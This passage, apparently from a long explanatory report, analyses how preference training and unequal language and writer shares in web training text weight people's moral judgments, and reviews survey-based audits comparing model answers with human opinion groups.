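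the average over all queries of (μᶻ − mᶻ) αᶻ is zero.

Over all queries, the model's choices therefore deliver as much of each feature as the labelled choices do. Since people by assumption care only about a weighted sum of the features, each person does as well, in expectation, as if every query were decided by a randomly drawn labeller. This is the paper's Proposition 4. It assumes that the same mix of queries occurs in training and in use, and it holds only on average, so the model may be far from the labellers' shares on a particular query.

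Corollary 1 also assumes that each labeller always gives the same answer to the same query, and that each labeller's share of the labels is the same for every query. Pooled training then has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship in which each labeller's chance of being chosen equals their share of the labels. If the shares vary with the query, training has the effect of a separate vote on each query, and the model's leaning follows the weighted average of the votes.

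Wojtowicz and colleagues call training on pooled labels "anonymous", meaning that it ignores who supplied each label. The resulting lottery is anonymous over the labellers only if they all supply the same number of labels, and anyone who supplies none has no chance in it. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that developers already set the weights by deciding who enters the labelling pool. Developers can change these weights later, but they can achieve only some outcomes by doing so.

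The corollary's assumption of firm labels also matters for honesty. A labeller who leans only slightly towards a response may choose it 55% of the time. When labels reflect preference strength in this way, people gain by exaggerating, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the gain never stops growing. A lottery can also serve people badly when a small group cares intensely about something and everyone else leans weakly the other way. In a dataset with 2,387 raters of chatbot responses, pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

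Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, reach a much less proportional result. They analyse training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If a share p of raters prefers response y to its rival, the best a model can do is to give y a probability proportional to

(the starting model's probability of y) × p^(1/β).

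Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, a split of 80% to 20% among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the trained model.

Under this formula, raters can also overrule writers. Suppose the pretraining text favours "fine" over "wrong" by 60 to 40, while raters favour "wrong" by 55 to 45. With β = 0.1, the finished model outputs "wrong" about 83% of the time. Without the penalty, the model would only maximise its score, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that such a model would follow 51% of raters and ignore the other 49%.

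The two analyses disagree because they stop at different points in the training process. Wojtowicz and colleagues have the preference model fitted to the labels make the choices directly. Slocum and colleagues include the usual next step, in which developers train the language model to score well on that preference model. If β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability, their formula also returns the raters' shares. At the values of β ordinarily used, the lottery becomes close to majority rule among raters, which would account for the uniformity that Taubenfeld and colleagues found.

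Slocum and colleagues also propose a form of training that can restore proportional shares. They got the best results from a setting between the standard method and full proportionality, because too much diversity made the text worse. Some of the disagreement among raters is probably noise, and where it is, favouring the majority does no harm.

### Systems that ignore everyone

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory to the finished system instead of its training. They write an AI system as a function

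f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the user's input, Y is the output, and each Pᵢ is what stakeholder i has said about how the system should respond. With X held fixed, f is a social choice function, which selects an outcome on the basis of people's preferences. The company that controls the system is not one of the stakeholders.

Anonymity in this model excludes dictatorships and any other rule that gives stakeholders different weights. But a system satisfies it trivially if it ignores stakeholders' preferences, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X), as in the case of the company that wrote its model's moral answers in advance. Bachmann and colleagues think that many current systems ignore preferences in this way. For that reason, and because AI affects some people more than others, they doubt that anonymity is a useful requirement here. They are more interested in conditions that give people real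 influence, beginning with participation, which requires that stating a preference never makes the outcome worse for the person who states it.

So a chatbot that takes no instructions from the public passes the anonymity test in their model, while the weighted average derived above fails it when applied to writers. Both results can be correct for the same chatbot because they concern different inputs. Bachmann and colleagues consider preferences that people submit to an existing f, whereas Anna's blog posts helped determine f itself. Influence on f is the relevant kind for asking whose moral judgments shape an answer, since it exists whether or not a developer consults anybody. It is harder to test directly, because exchanging two people's judgments would mean rewriting their texts and retraining the model.

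### A question asked in Swahili

The weights in the formula depend on the context, and people who write only in English never produce a Swahili context, so they have no weight there. Given a prompt in Swahili, an ideal model would therefore answer as Swahili writers do, with more weight on the most prolific. English's share of all websites, about half, would make no difference. Unequal amounts of text can explain why some Swahili writers count for more than others, but if English writers also influence the answers in Swahili, there must be another cause.

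Real models' answers do not vary with the language of the prompt in any regular way. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared how models portray gender when they generate media with what they state when asked directly. Switching from English to Hindi or Yoruba, with the country held fixed, changed the gap by about one point on the rating scale. Switching to Swahili changed it by 0.4, and switching to Hausa had no detectable effect. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no significant difference between English and Chinese prompts on most value dimensions.

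When the prompt's language does change a model's answers, they don't always move towards the views of the local population. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that prompts in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's less so, and these opposite shifts can't both be towards the views of the same writers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used local languages to predict survey answers in 27 countries, and accuracy rose for many pairs of language and model but fell for others. A poor match with surveys doesn't refute the formula, because survey respondents are not the same people as a language's online writers.

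One likely cause is extrapolation. A model trained on little Swahili text about gambling has to rely on what it learned from other text, mostly in English. Suppose 80% of Swahili writers say gambling is "wrong" and 30% of English writers do. If half of the model's answer in Swahili came from English patterns, "wrong" would have a probability of 55%. If two thirds did, the probability would be 47% and the most likely answer would change.

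Research on models' internal representations makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that for sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, models first form representations close to English for words that carry meaning, then move to the target language. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models work more in the language of the prompt, although their intermediate predictions were usually more accurate and stable in English. Neither result shows that the English representations carry English writers' moral views.

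Post-training may also weight people's judgments unequally. If most raters compare English responses and the scoring function carries over to Swahili, those raters' preferences will also influence Swahili answers, in the sharpened form that Slocum and colleagues describe. Swahili writers would have no corresponding way to influence English answers.

### Text as a ballot

A voter's ballot states a choice, but writers also present views they may not hold. A historian quotes defenders of slavery, a novelist gives a murderer persuasive lines, and a reporter sets out both sides of a debate about casinos. The term fᵢ(y | x) covers all of this, since it describes what a person writes after certain words, whatever that person believes. Context helps to separate the cases, because quotation marks and phrases such as "he claimed" change what is likely to follow, but the derivation does not guarantee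 that a direct question will bring out the writers' sincere judgments.

The same looseness also allows people who have written nothing to have some weight. If a journalist interviews Bala and prints what he thinks of gambling, his judgment enters the training text with the journalist's weight. This weakens the claim that people like him have zero weight, though he doesn't control whether anyone interviews him or how accurately they quote him.

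Elections also fix in advance how many ballots each voter gets. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best strategy under a random dictatorship, but only if people's weights do not depend on what they report. On the web, writers choose how much they post, which partly determines their weight. Anna could double her weight relative to Carmen's by posting everything twice, unless the developer removes the duplicates. Even then, rewording the second copy might get it past the filter.

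## How unequal the weights are in real training text

About 41% of the web pages in the main public source of training text are in English, which some 18% of the world's people speak. The gaps between other languages are much wider, and within a language a few websites can supply most of the text. Audits measure these weights fairly well by language but poorly by writer.

### Languages and their speakers

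Most of the public evidence comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new sample of the web roughly every month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as a foundation for training most language models and says its archive holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl reports 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl.

Software labels each HTML page with its main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 40.6% of pages were in English, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages in the March crawl with the number of people who speak each, including second-language speakers.

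A language's relative weight is its share of the text divided by its speakers' share of the world population. A relative weight of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table uses the March shares and a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of people | Share of pages | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.5 |
| English | 1,500 | 18% | 41.06% | 2.3 |
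| Chinese | 1,100 | 13% | 4.99% | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 600 | 7.2% | 1.5% (news articles only) | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16% | 0.003% | 0.02 |

The figures for Hindi are rougher than the others. The speaker count comes from *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), and the text share comes from *Infini-News* (2026), which covers Common Crawl's separate news archive. A language's share of news text can differ a good deal from its share of the rest of the web. Chinese, for example, makes up 5% of the general crawl but just over 1% of the news archive.

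Per speaker, Czech has about 500 times as much text as Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. English has more than a hundred times as much as Kinyarwanda, but is less overweighted than Czech. Its 1.5 billion speakers include many who learned it as a second language and publish in another language, or not at all. Burkert and colleagues warn that the labelling software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so some of the lowest shares may be too low.

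### The web and the crawl

Part of this imbalance may come from the crawler rather than the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, puts English at only 20% of all web pages, Chinese at 19%, Hindi at 3.8% and Arabic at 3.7%. Dividing these by the same shares of people gives relative weights of 1.1 for English, 1.4 for Chinese, 0.52 for Hindi and 0.82 for Arabic, all much closer to 1 than the weights in the crawl.

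The relative weight in the crawl is then a product of two factors, the skew of the web and the skew of the crawl:

(share of crawl ÷ share of people) = (share of web ÷ share of people) × (share of crawl ÷ share of web).

| Language | Web relative to people | Crawl relative to web | Crawl relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

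On these numbers, the crawl doubles English's share and cuts Arabic's by more than four fifths. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and has asked speakers of other languages for help. Its crawler also skips websites that refuse it and pages behind a login, which leaves out much of social media.

OBDILCI's figures are partly estimates, however, and other counts differ. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports English on 63.6% of websites in January 2022 and 49.4% in January 2026. Some of the gap between the two sources may come from how they count languages. OBDILCI finds that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, and a count of one language per website would miss most of those versions. A preference for popular websites does not explain the English share, because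 OBDILCI puts English at only 22% of pages even on the million most visited sites. It may help to explain the Chinese share, which drops to 2.8% on those sites.

If OBDILCI is roughly right, a great deal of Arabic text exists that nobody has collected, and better crawling could recover it. Crawling would recover much less if the web is as English as W3Techs' figures suggest.

### From the crawl to the training mix

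Developers filter the crawl before training and choose how much of each source to use, and both steps can shift the weights.

Filtering seems to change the balance among languages other than English only moderately. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports the makeup of FineWeb-2, a large filtered collection of non-English web text. Russian accounts for 13.3% of documents, Mandarin Chinese for 12.7%, German for 9.4% and Standard Arabic for 1.3%. The non-English part of the March crawl was 8.5% Chinese, 10.1% German and 1.1% Arabic. FineWeb-2 draws on earlier crawls, so the comparison is loose, but of these three languages only Chinese has a much different share. African languages had very little text even before filtering, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) puts their combined share of FineWeb-2 at less than 0.5%.

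Quality filters matter more for the balance within a language. For 20 large languages, including Arabic, the Apertus developers kept only the top 10% or 33% of FineWeb-2 documents by quality score. For all other languages, they drew documents at random. A random draw leaves each writer's expected share of the language's text unchanged, while filtering by quality score shifts weight towards writers whose pages score highly.

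Removing duplicates brings training data closer to one vote per text. More than half the documents in some widely used data mixes have at least one duplicate, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). If a hundred websites republish the same opinion column, its writer has a hundred times the weight of a single copy unless the extra copies are removed.

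Repeated passes do the opposite. If a source has a share s of the text and the developer goes through it k times while using everything else once, its share becomes

ks ÷ (1 + (k − 1)s).

A source that makes up 3% of the text rises to 8.5% if it is used three times and the rest is used once. Wikipedia, books and popular online articles are obvious candidates for repetition. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) observes that developers often take them as models of good writing. Developers can also repeat text in a small language on purpose, as in *AfriqueLLM*, which used its Hausa text three times.

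Sampling choices can shift the weights by accident. *TokEval* (2026) describes research models whose training text was 36.9% English web pages, 33.4% web pages in 30 other languages, 16% mathematics and 13.6% code, measured in bytes. The researchers set a sampling weight for each language, but average document length differs between languages, so the byte shares drifted. Among the 30 languages, Russian's share rose from 32.9% in FineWeb-2 to 54.2% in the final mix, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%. Hindi made up about 0.1% of the whole mix.

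A language's share of a collection also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. In the German academic web collection that *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes, Latin makes up 0.3% of the HTML documents but 4.3% of the tokens, because a few of the Latin documents are very long. Page shares from Common Crawl therefore only approximate a language's weight, measured as its share of tokens.

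Few companies publish the mix of languages in their models' training text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) names Meta's Llama 2 as one of the exceptions, and estimates the mix for other models by having each generate 100,000 pieces of text and counting the languages. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) repeats an earlier survey's figure of about 92% English for ChatGPT's training text, which suggests that a final mix can differ a lot from the crawl.

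### Writers within a language

Counting text by language hides most of the inequality between people, because speakers of the same language contribute unequal amounts. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* examined OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its developers collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Of the collection's 311,000 web domains, 1% supplied 75% of the documents.

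A single domain can contain the work of many authors, though. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, points out that in Common Crawl's index, blogspot.com stands for every blog on the Blogger service. A newspaper's domain likewise covers hundreds of reporters. Text is therefore probably less concentrated among writers than among domains, although some people publish on many domains. Books record their authors more reliably. In Books3, a collection of books for training, the most prevalent authors are American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

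Filters then remove some writers more often than others. *AboutMe* (2024) collected website owners' descriptions of themselves and ran ten quality and language filters over their websites. Some quality filters in effect selected by subject, and language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that filters can exclude whole communities and favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds African American Language underrepresented in open training collections, and notes that the banned-word list used to filter one of them, C4, removes a disproportionate amount of it.

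These filters bear on anonymity more directly than differences in volume do. People may write more because of what they think, so it is hard to tell whether unequal volume is a failure to treat writers alike. But a person's dialect or home region doesn't change with their view of gambling. If two writers swapped views but kept their own dialects, a filter that tends to remove pages in one dialect would still tend to remove the same person's pages.

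### Text without a clear voter

Researchers cannot simply count the writers, because web text often lacks information about who wrote it, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) notes. For many small languages, the text may not express any living speaker's judgment. In 70% of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2* (2025), more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A model could learn much of its morality in these languages from translated scripture, whether or not today's speakers agree with it.

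Governments and public broadcasters also produce a notable share of the text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.0% of the Hausa pages. Most of those Uyghur pages come from state-controlled outlets, while nearly all of those Hausa pages come from independent public broadcasters. A broadcaster's interview is therefore one of the likelier ways for Bala's view of gambling to reach a model in Hausa.

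Translation can give one writer extra weight, because a company that publishes the same page in five languages has five pages in the crawl, and removing exact copies will not catch them. Machine-written text is even harder to attribute to anyone. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models generated about 40% of the roughly ten trillion tokens Microsoft trained Phi-4 on. Such text reflects some mixture of the earlier models' training data and the prompt writers' choices, and no audit can yet divide the weight between them.

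Even when people wrote the text, its language is a poor guide to their culture. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) assigns web documents to regions and finds that the text for the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa is mostly in English. Those regions' other main languages supply at most 5% of it. Counting by language would group all of this English text with American newspapers. People within a culture also disagree about morality. In the Pew survey, 29% of Americans called gambling unacceptable.

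### The effective number of voices

One number can summarise how unequal a set of weights is. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the shares of the total weight, the effective number of voices is

1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The effective number is n when all n shares are equal, and it falls towards 1 as one share approaches the whole. In the earlier group of five, Anna had 3/7 of the weight and the others had 1/7 each, so the effective number is 1 ÷ (9/49 + 4/49) = 49/13, or about 3.8.

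The number of effective voices measures how unequal the weights are, not how much power each person has. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 2.3 effective voices, although the first person decides everything under weighted majority voting. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 give only 2.1, although any two of the three people can outvote the third.

If each language is treated as a single voter, the shares in the March crawl give slightly more than 5 effective voices. This calculation assumes that no language missing from Burkert and colleagues' list has a much larger share than German's 6%. OBDILCI's estimates for the whole web give about 11. For the web pages in the *TokEval* mix, the number is below 3 because English and Russian together make up almost four fifths of them.

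The same formula applied to websites gives an upper limit for OpenWebText. Suppose the top 1% of domains share their 75% of the documents equally, and the other 99% share the remaining 25% equally. This is the most even distribution consistent with the audit, and it gives about 5,500 effective voices out of 311,000 domains. The true number must be lower, since the largest domains are not all the same size. Nobody can do this calculation for writers until they have been identified.

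### Whether any language has half the weight

English is the most common language in Common Crawl, at about 41%. Its share can be higher in training mixes. English makes up 52% of the web text in the *TokEval* mix, and the older estimate for ChatGPT was 92%. Wilson and colleagues find that English-only collections account for 57% of the volume of language-labeled text datasets on Hugging Face, though nobody trains a model on all of them together.

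Under weighted majority voting, a group with more than half the weight is sure to decide every question only if its members all vote the same way. English writers don't, so the outcome depends on how many of them side with writers in other languages. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who writes in another language agrees. If English has 52% of the weight, they win once about 4% of the English side, counted by weight, joins them, but if English has 92%, they need about 46% of it.

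Suppose, for example, that English writers are divided on gambling as Americans were in the Pew survey, with 29% calling it unacceptable, and that all other writers call it unacceptable. That view has about 63% of the total weight and wins if English makes up 52% of the text, but it has about 35% and loses if English makes up 92%. Writers in other languages are divided too. If only half of them call gambling unacceptable, the view has about 39% of the weight and loses even when English makes up 52%.

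These calculations treat a language's share of all text as its weight on every question, regardless of the question's subject or language. They also assume that the model always gives the likeliest answer. If it instead samples answers in proportion to their predicted probabilities, a language whose share of the text rises from 49% to 51% gains only two percentage points of influence.

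## Whose opinions models give when asked survey questions

Researchers can give the same opinion poll to a language model and to people, then compare the answers to see which group the model most resembles. When the prompt names no country, models' answers tend to resemble those of Western respondents, and they match some American groups better than others. This is only weak evidence of how much weight each group has, because a model's answers can be closest to those of a group that had no influence on them.

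### Scoring a model against a group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the usual method. They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. To compare a model with a group, they took these steps:

1. Give the model a question with lettered options and the word "Answer:".
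2. Note the probability of each letter as the next token, leave out the option of refusing, and rescale the rest to add up to one.
3. Work out what share of the group chose each option, correcting for people the poll over- or undersampled.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
5. Turn the distance into a score and average the scores over all questions.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, W. With the options in order, it is the least amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of places it moves. If a question has N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

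the average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1).

Suppose a question asks whether gambling is always, sometimes or never wrong. A group splits 20%, 30% and 50%, and a model gives probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. Matching the group requires moving 10 percentage points from "sometimes" to "always" and 40 from "sometimes" to "never", so W = 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

Santurkar and colleagues call this score the model's representativeness. A model would score 1 against the whole population if it gave each answer as often as an American picked by an equal-chance lottery would.

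### American groups

None of the nine models they tested came near that. Each of the 60 groups matched the American public as a whole better than any model did. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The opinions of models with only pretraining were closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's models also trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this group resembles the raters OpenAI used, many of whom were young and had a college degree. No model closely matched people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers, and almost none of OpenAI's raters were over 65.

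A similarly tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the pattern of the untuned models, which weakens the apparent evidence that the raters' weight changed the answers. The resemblance also varied by topic. OpenAI's models, though generally liberal, gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

Santurkar and colleagues also told models to answer as a member of a given group. This usually brought the models' answers a little closer to that group's, but the models still matched the same groups worst.

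### Comparisons between countries

Most international comparisons use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies that found models closer to Western values than to others. Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of national populations. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed GPT models on a map of the world's cultures, with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression values.

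*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mapping exercise with newer models. When Google's Gemma 4 was asked to answer as a typical person, its answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's position, but not all the way.

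Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of asking. They asked four models 101 questions from the survey, for 13 combinations of language and country, and made them choose one option per question. They measured how far each choice was from the answers of people interviewed in the same language and, if the prompt named a country, in that country. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

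Part of this distance is unavoidable. If a yes-or-no question splits a country evenly, either answer is 0.5 away. The table therefore shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model's answers, with negative numbers where they moved further away.

| Model | Question in the local language | User names their country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
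|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three models, and reduced the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Gemini's figure excludes the fifth of the questions it did not clearly answer. The improvement was largest on religion. The models did poorly on questions about democracy and trust in institutions, however the researchers asked them.

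### An audit with doubtful benchmarks

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* examined advice rather than poll answers. Its ten dilemmas include an arranged marriage, a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, and an employee who thinks the manager is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to users from ten countries. Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The audit then subtracted the World Values Survey benchmark for the user's country from the ratings.

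On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. Among the dilemmas, the one about the wife's career had the largest gap, also 1.85.

The benchmarks appear to be wrong, however. The audit uses Q71 to measure attitudes to authority, but the catalogue entry for the American data of the World Values Survey (2024) lists it as a question about confidence in the government. It uses Q75 to measure attitudes to gender, but the German entry (World Values Survey, 2023) lists it as confidence in universities. The audit also treats Q31 as a question about obedience and Q45 as one about divorce, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues class Q31 under gender equality and Q45 under traditional authority. Of the five items, only the one on religion, the benchmark for two of the ten dilemmas, is not in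 doubt. Some national benchmarks are also exactly 1 or 5, which the audit describes as the ends of the survey's answer scale. A national average can equal 1 or 5 only if every respondent gave that answer.

So the figures for Nigeria and Japan don't reliably measure how far the advice departs from local values. The ratings of the advice don't depend on the benchmarks, though, and they averaged 4.2 for Americans, 3.8 for Nigerians who named their country, and about 3.0 for Indians. The models do adjust their advice to the user's country, but the audit can't show whether they adjust it enough.

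### Concentrated answers

Models' answers vary much less than people's. Abels and colleagues found this even when they told models which country to represent. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the difference with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 1 if every option is equally likely. Human answers averaged 0.75, while those of six models told to respond as members of particular groups averaged 0.32.

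Liu and colleagues also asked the models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. The stated percentages were slightly more spread out than the human answers, at 0.85, and much closer to them overall. But on 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it had to answer.

Stated percentages therefore show what a model can predict about people, which may be a lot. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how groups of Europeans differ from their national average. They got the direction right for about 79% to 83% of the differences too large to be sampling noise. A model can have this knowledge and still give everyone the same answer when asked for its own view.

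### Reward models

Researchers can also compare polls with reward models, the scoring functions that developers fit to raters' choices. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven publicly available reward models to score every possible answer to questions from OpinionQA and from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Elle then converted the scores into probabilities.

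How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, with scores against all PRISM respondents ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. The order in which models matched different groups varied much less. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with little formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. People with strong political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

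OpenAI's tuned models resembled different people. Both results can be right, since the seven reward models are not OpenAI's. Still, it would be surprising if poor and less educated Southerners had carried unusual weight in the training of all seven.

### Answer order and even splits

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for rankings like these. They asked 43 models 25 factual questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance, so the true distribution of answers is known. The models' answers depended heavily on how the options were labelled and ordered. All 43 substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", regardless of its content.

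To correct for this, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The untuned models then gave almost every option the same probability. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

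A model that splits its answers evenly will look closest to whichever group is most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA as well. Among income, political and religious groups, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give answers closest to an even split, and the untuned models had seemed to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people are among the furthest from an even split. The same explanation may account for some of Elle's ranking, since people with low incomes also rank near the top there.

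Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options. That check deals with a model's preference for certain answer letters, but a model with no view on a question will still look like an evenly divided group, whatever the order of the options.

Liu and colleagues compared the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1, an open model, with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions, without asking the model to represent any of them. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options. When Liu and colleagues combined the stated percentages with the model's actual answers, Mongolia dropped to tenth.

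The objection applies less directly to a model that nearly always gives the same answer when asked the same question, as many current models do. On a yes-or-no question, such a model's score against a group is the share of the group that gives the model's answer. An evenly split group always scores 0.5, while a group with a large majority scores close to 1 if the majority agrees with the model and close to 0 if it doesn't. This creates a different distortion, because the model will look most like groups that agree with it by large majorities.

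### What a good match can hide

A model can also score high by matching the average person. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had models answer four survey questions as each of several hundred kinds of people, described by country, age, sex, education and so on. The median accuracy score was 0.83, but always guessing the survey average did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The models were poor at reproducing which groups differ from which, with a median score of 0.06 on a scale where 0 means missing the pattern entirely and 1 means getting it right.

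Scores for single questions also leave out how a person's answers fit together, which is the subject of judgment aggregation. In the example about animals and pain, drawing answers to p, q and r separately matches the three people's distribution of answers to each question exactly, yet almost half of the resulting sets of answers are inconsistent.

Williams and colleagues tested for a related problem in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. To make it represent each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, they either described the group in the prompt or used a version trained further on posts from online forums for that group. Both methods brought answers to single questions closer to the survey's, and further training did so more. The researchers then checked whether answers to the same pairs of questions rose and fell together across groups as in the survey. The correlation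 between the model's pattern and the survey's was 0.16 with prompts and 0.09 with further training, while the correlation between the patterns from two random halves of the human respondents was 0.999. Larger models might do better, but the result shows that a closer match on single questions need not bring a closer match to the pattern across questions.

### Nearness and weight

Suppose two groups write all the text about gambling. Group A writes 95% of it and calls gambling wrong in 55% of what it writes. Group B writes the other 5% and calls gambling wrong in 90% of what it writes. Together, they call gambling wrong in 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 57%, of the pooled text.

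| | Share of text | Says gambling is wrong | Score if the model samples in proportion | Score if it always gives the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Group B | 5% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If the model samples its answers in proportion to the text, it is closer to group A. With two groups, the model is always closer to the one with more weight, because its distance from each group is the other group's weight times the distance between the groups.

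If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it says "wrong" every time, which is much closer to group B's answers than to group A's. But group A's text alone gives "wrong" a 52% share, so the model would say "wrong" whatever group B wrote. An auditor who assumed that the group closest to the model had the most influence on it would mistakenly pick group B.

With three groups, sampling answers in proportion to each group's share of the text can still mislead. Suppose two groups each wrote 48% of the text, one always calling gambling wrong and the other never, and a third group wrote 4% and is evenly divided. The model answers "wrong" half the time, which matches the third group exactly, but it would do the same if that group had written nothing.

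Scores can also be compatible with any weights at all. If 70% of each of two groups call gambling wrong, the pooled share is 70% whether the first group wrote 1% of the text or 99%. In general, if a and b are the two groups' shares and m is the model's, the first group's weight under proportional sampling is

(m − b)/(a − b),

which has no value when a = b. When the groups almost agree, the estimate is too sensitive to be useful. With a = 70%, b = 68% and m = 69%, the first group's weight comes out at one half. If the measurement of m is off by a single point, the weight could be anything from zero to one. Groups have to disagree strongly before the answers reveal much about their weights, and real answers also reflect post-training, which the formula leaves out. A company that chose its model's answers itself might happen to agree with well-educated liberals, and they would then get the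 highest score without having had any weight.

A low score against the whole population doesn't show that a model violates anonymity. Suppose 60% of a country thinks gambling is wrong. A model that follows the majority on every question treats everyone alike, but it scores only 0.6 because it always says "wrong". A model whose developer set it to say "wrong" 60% of the time scores 1, even though it ignores everyone's views. A single poll can't show which model responds to people's views, because it records only one profile of judgments. To measure influence, researchers have to change the texts or the ratings and see whether the answers change.

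## Tracing moral and political answers back to the training text

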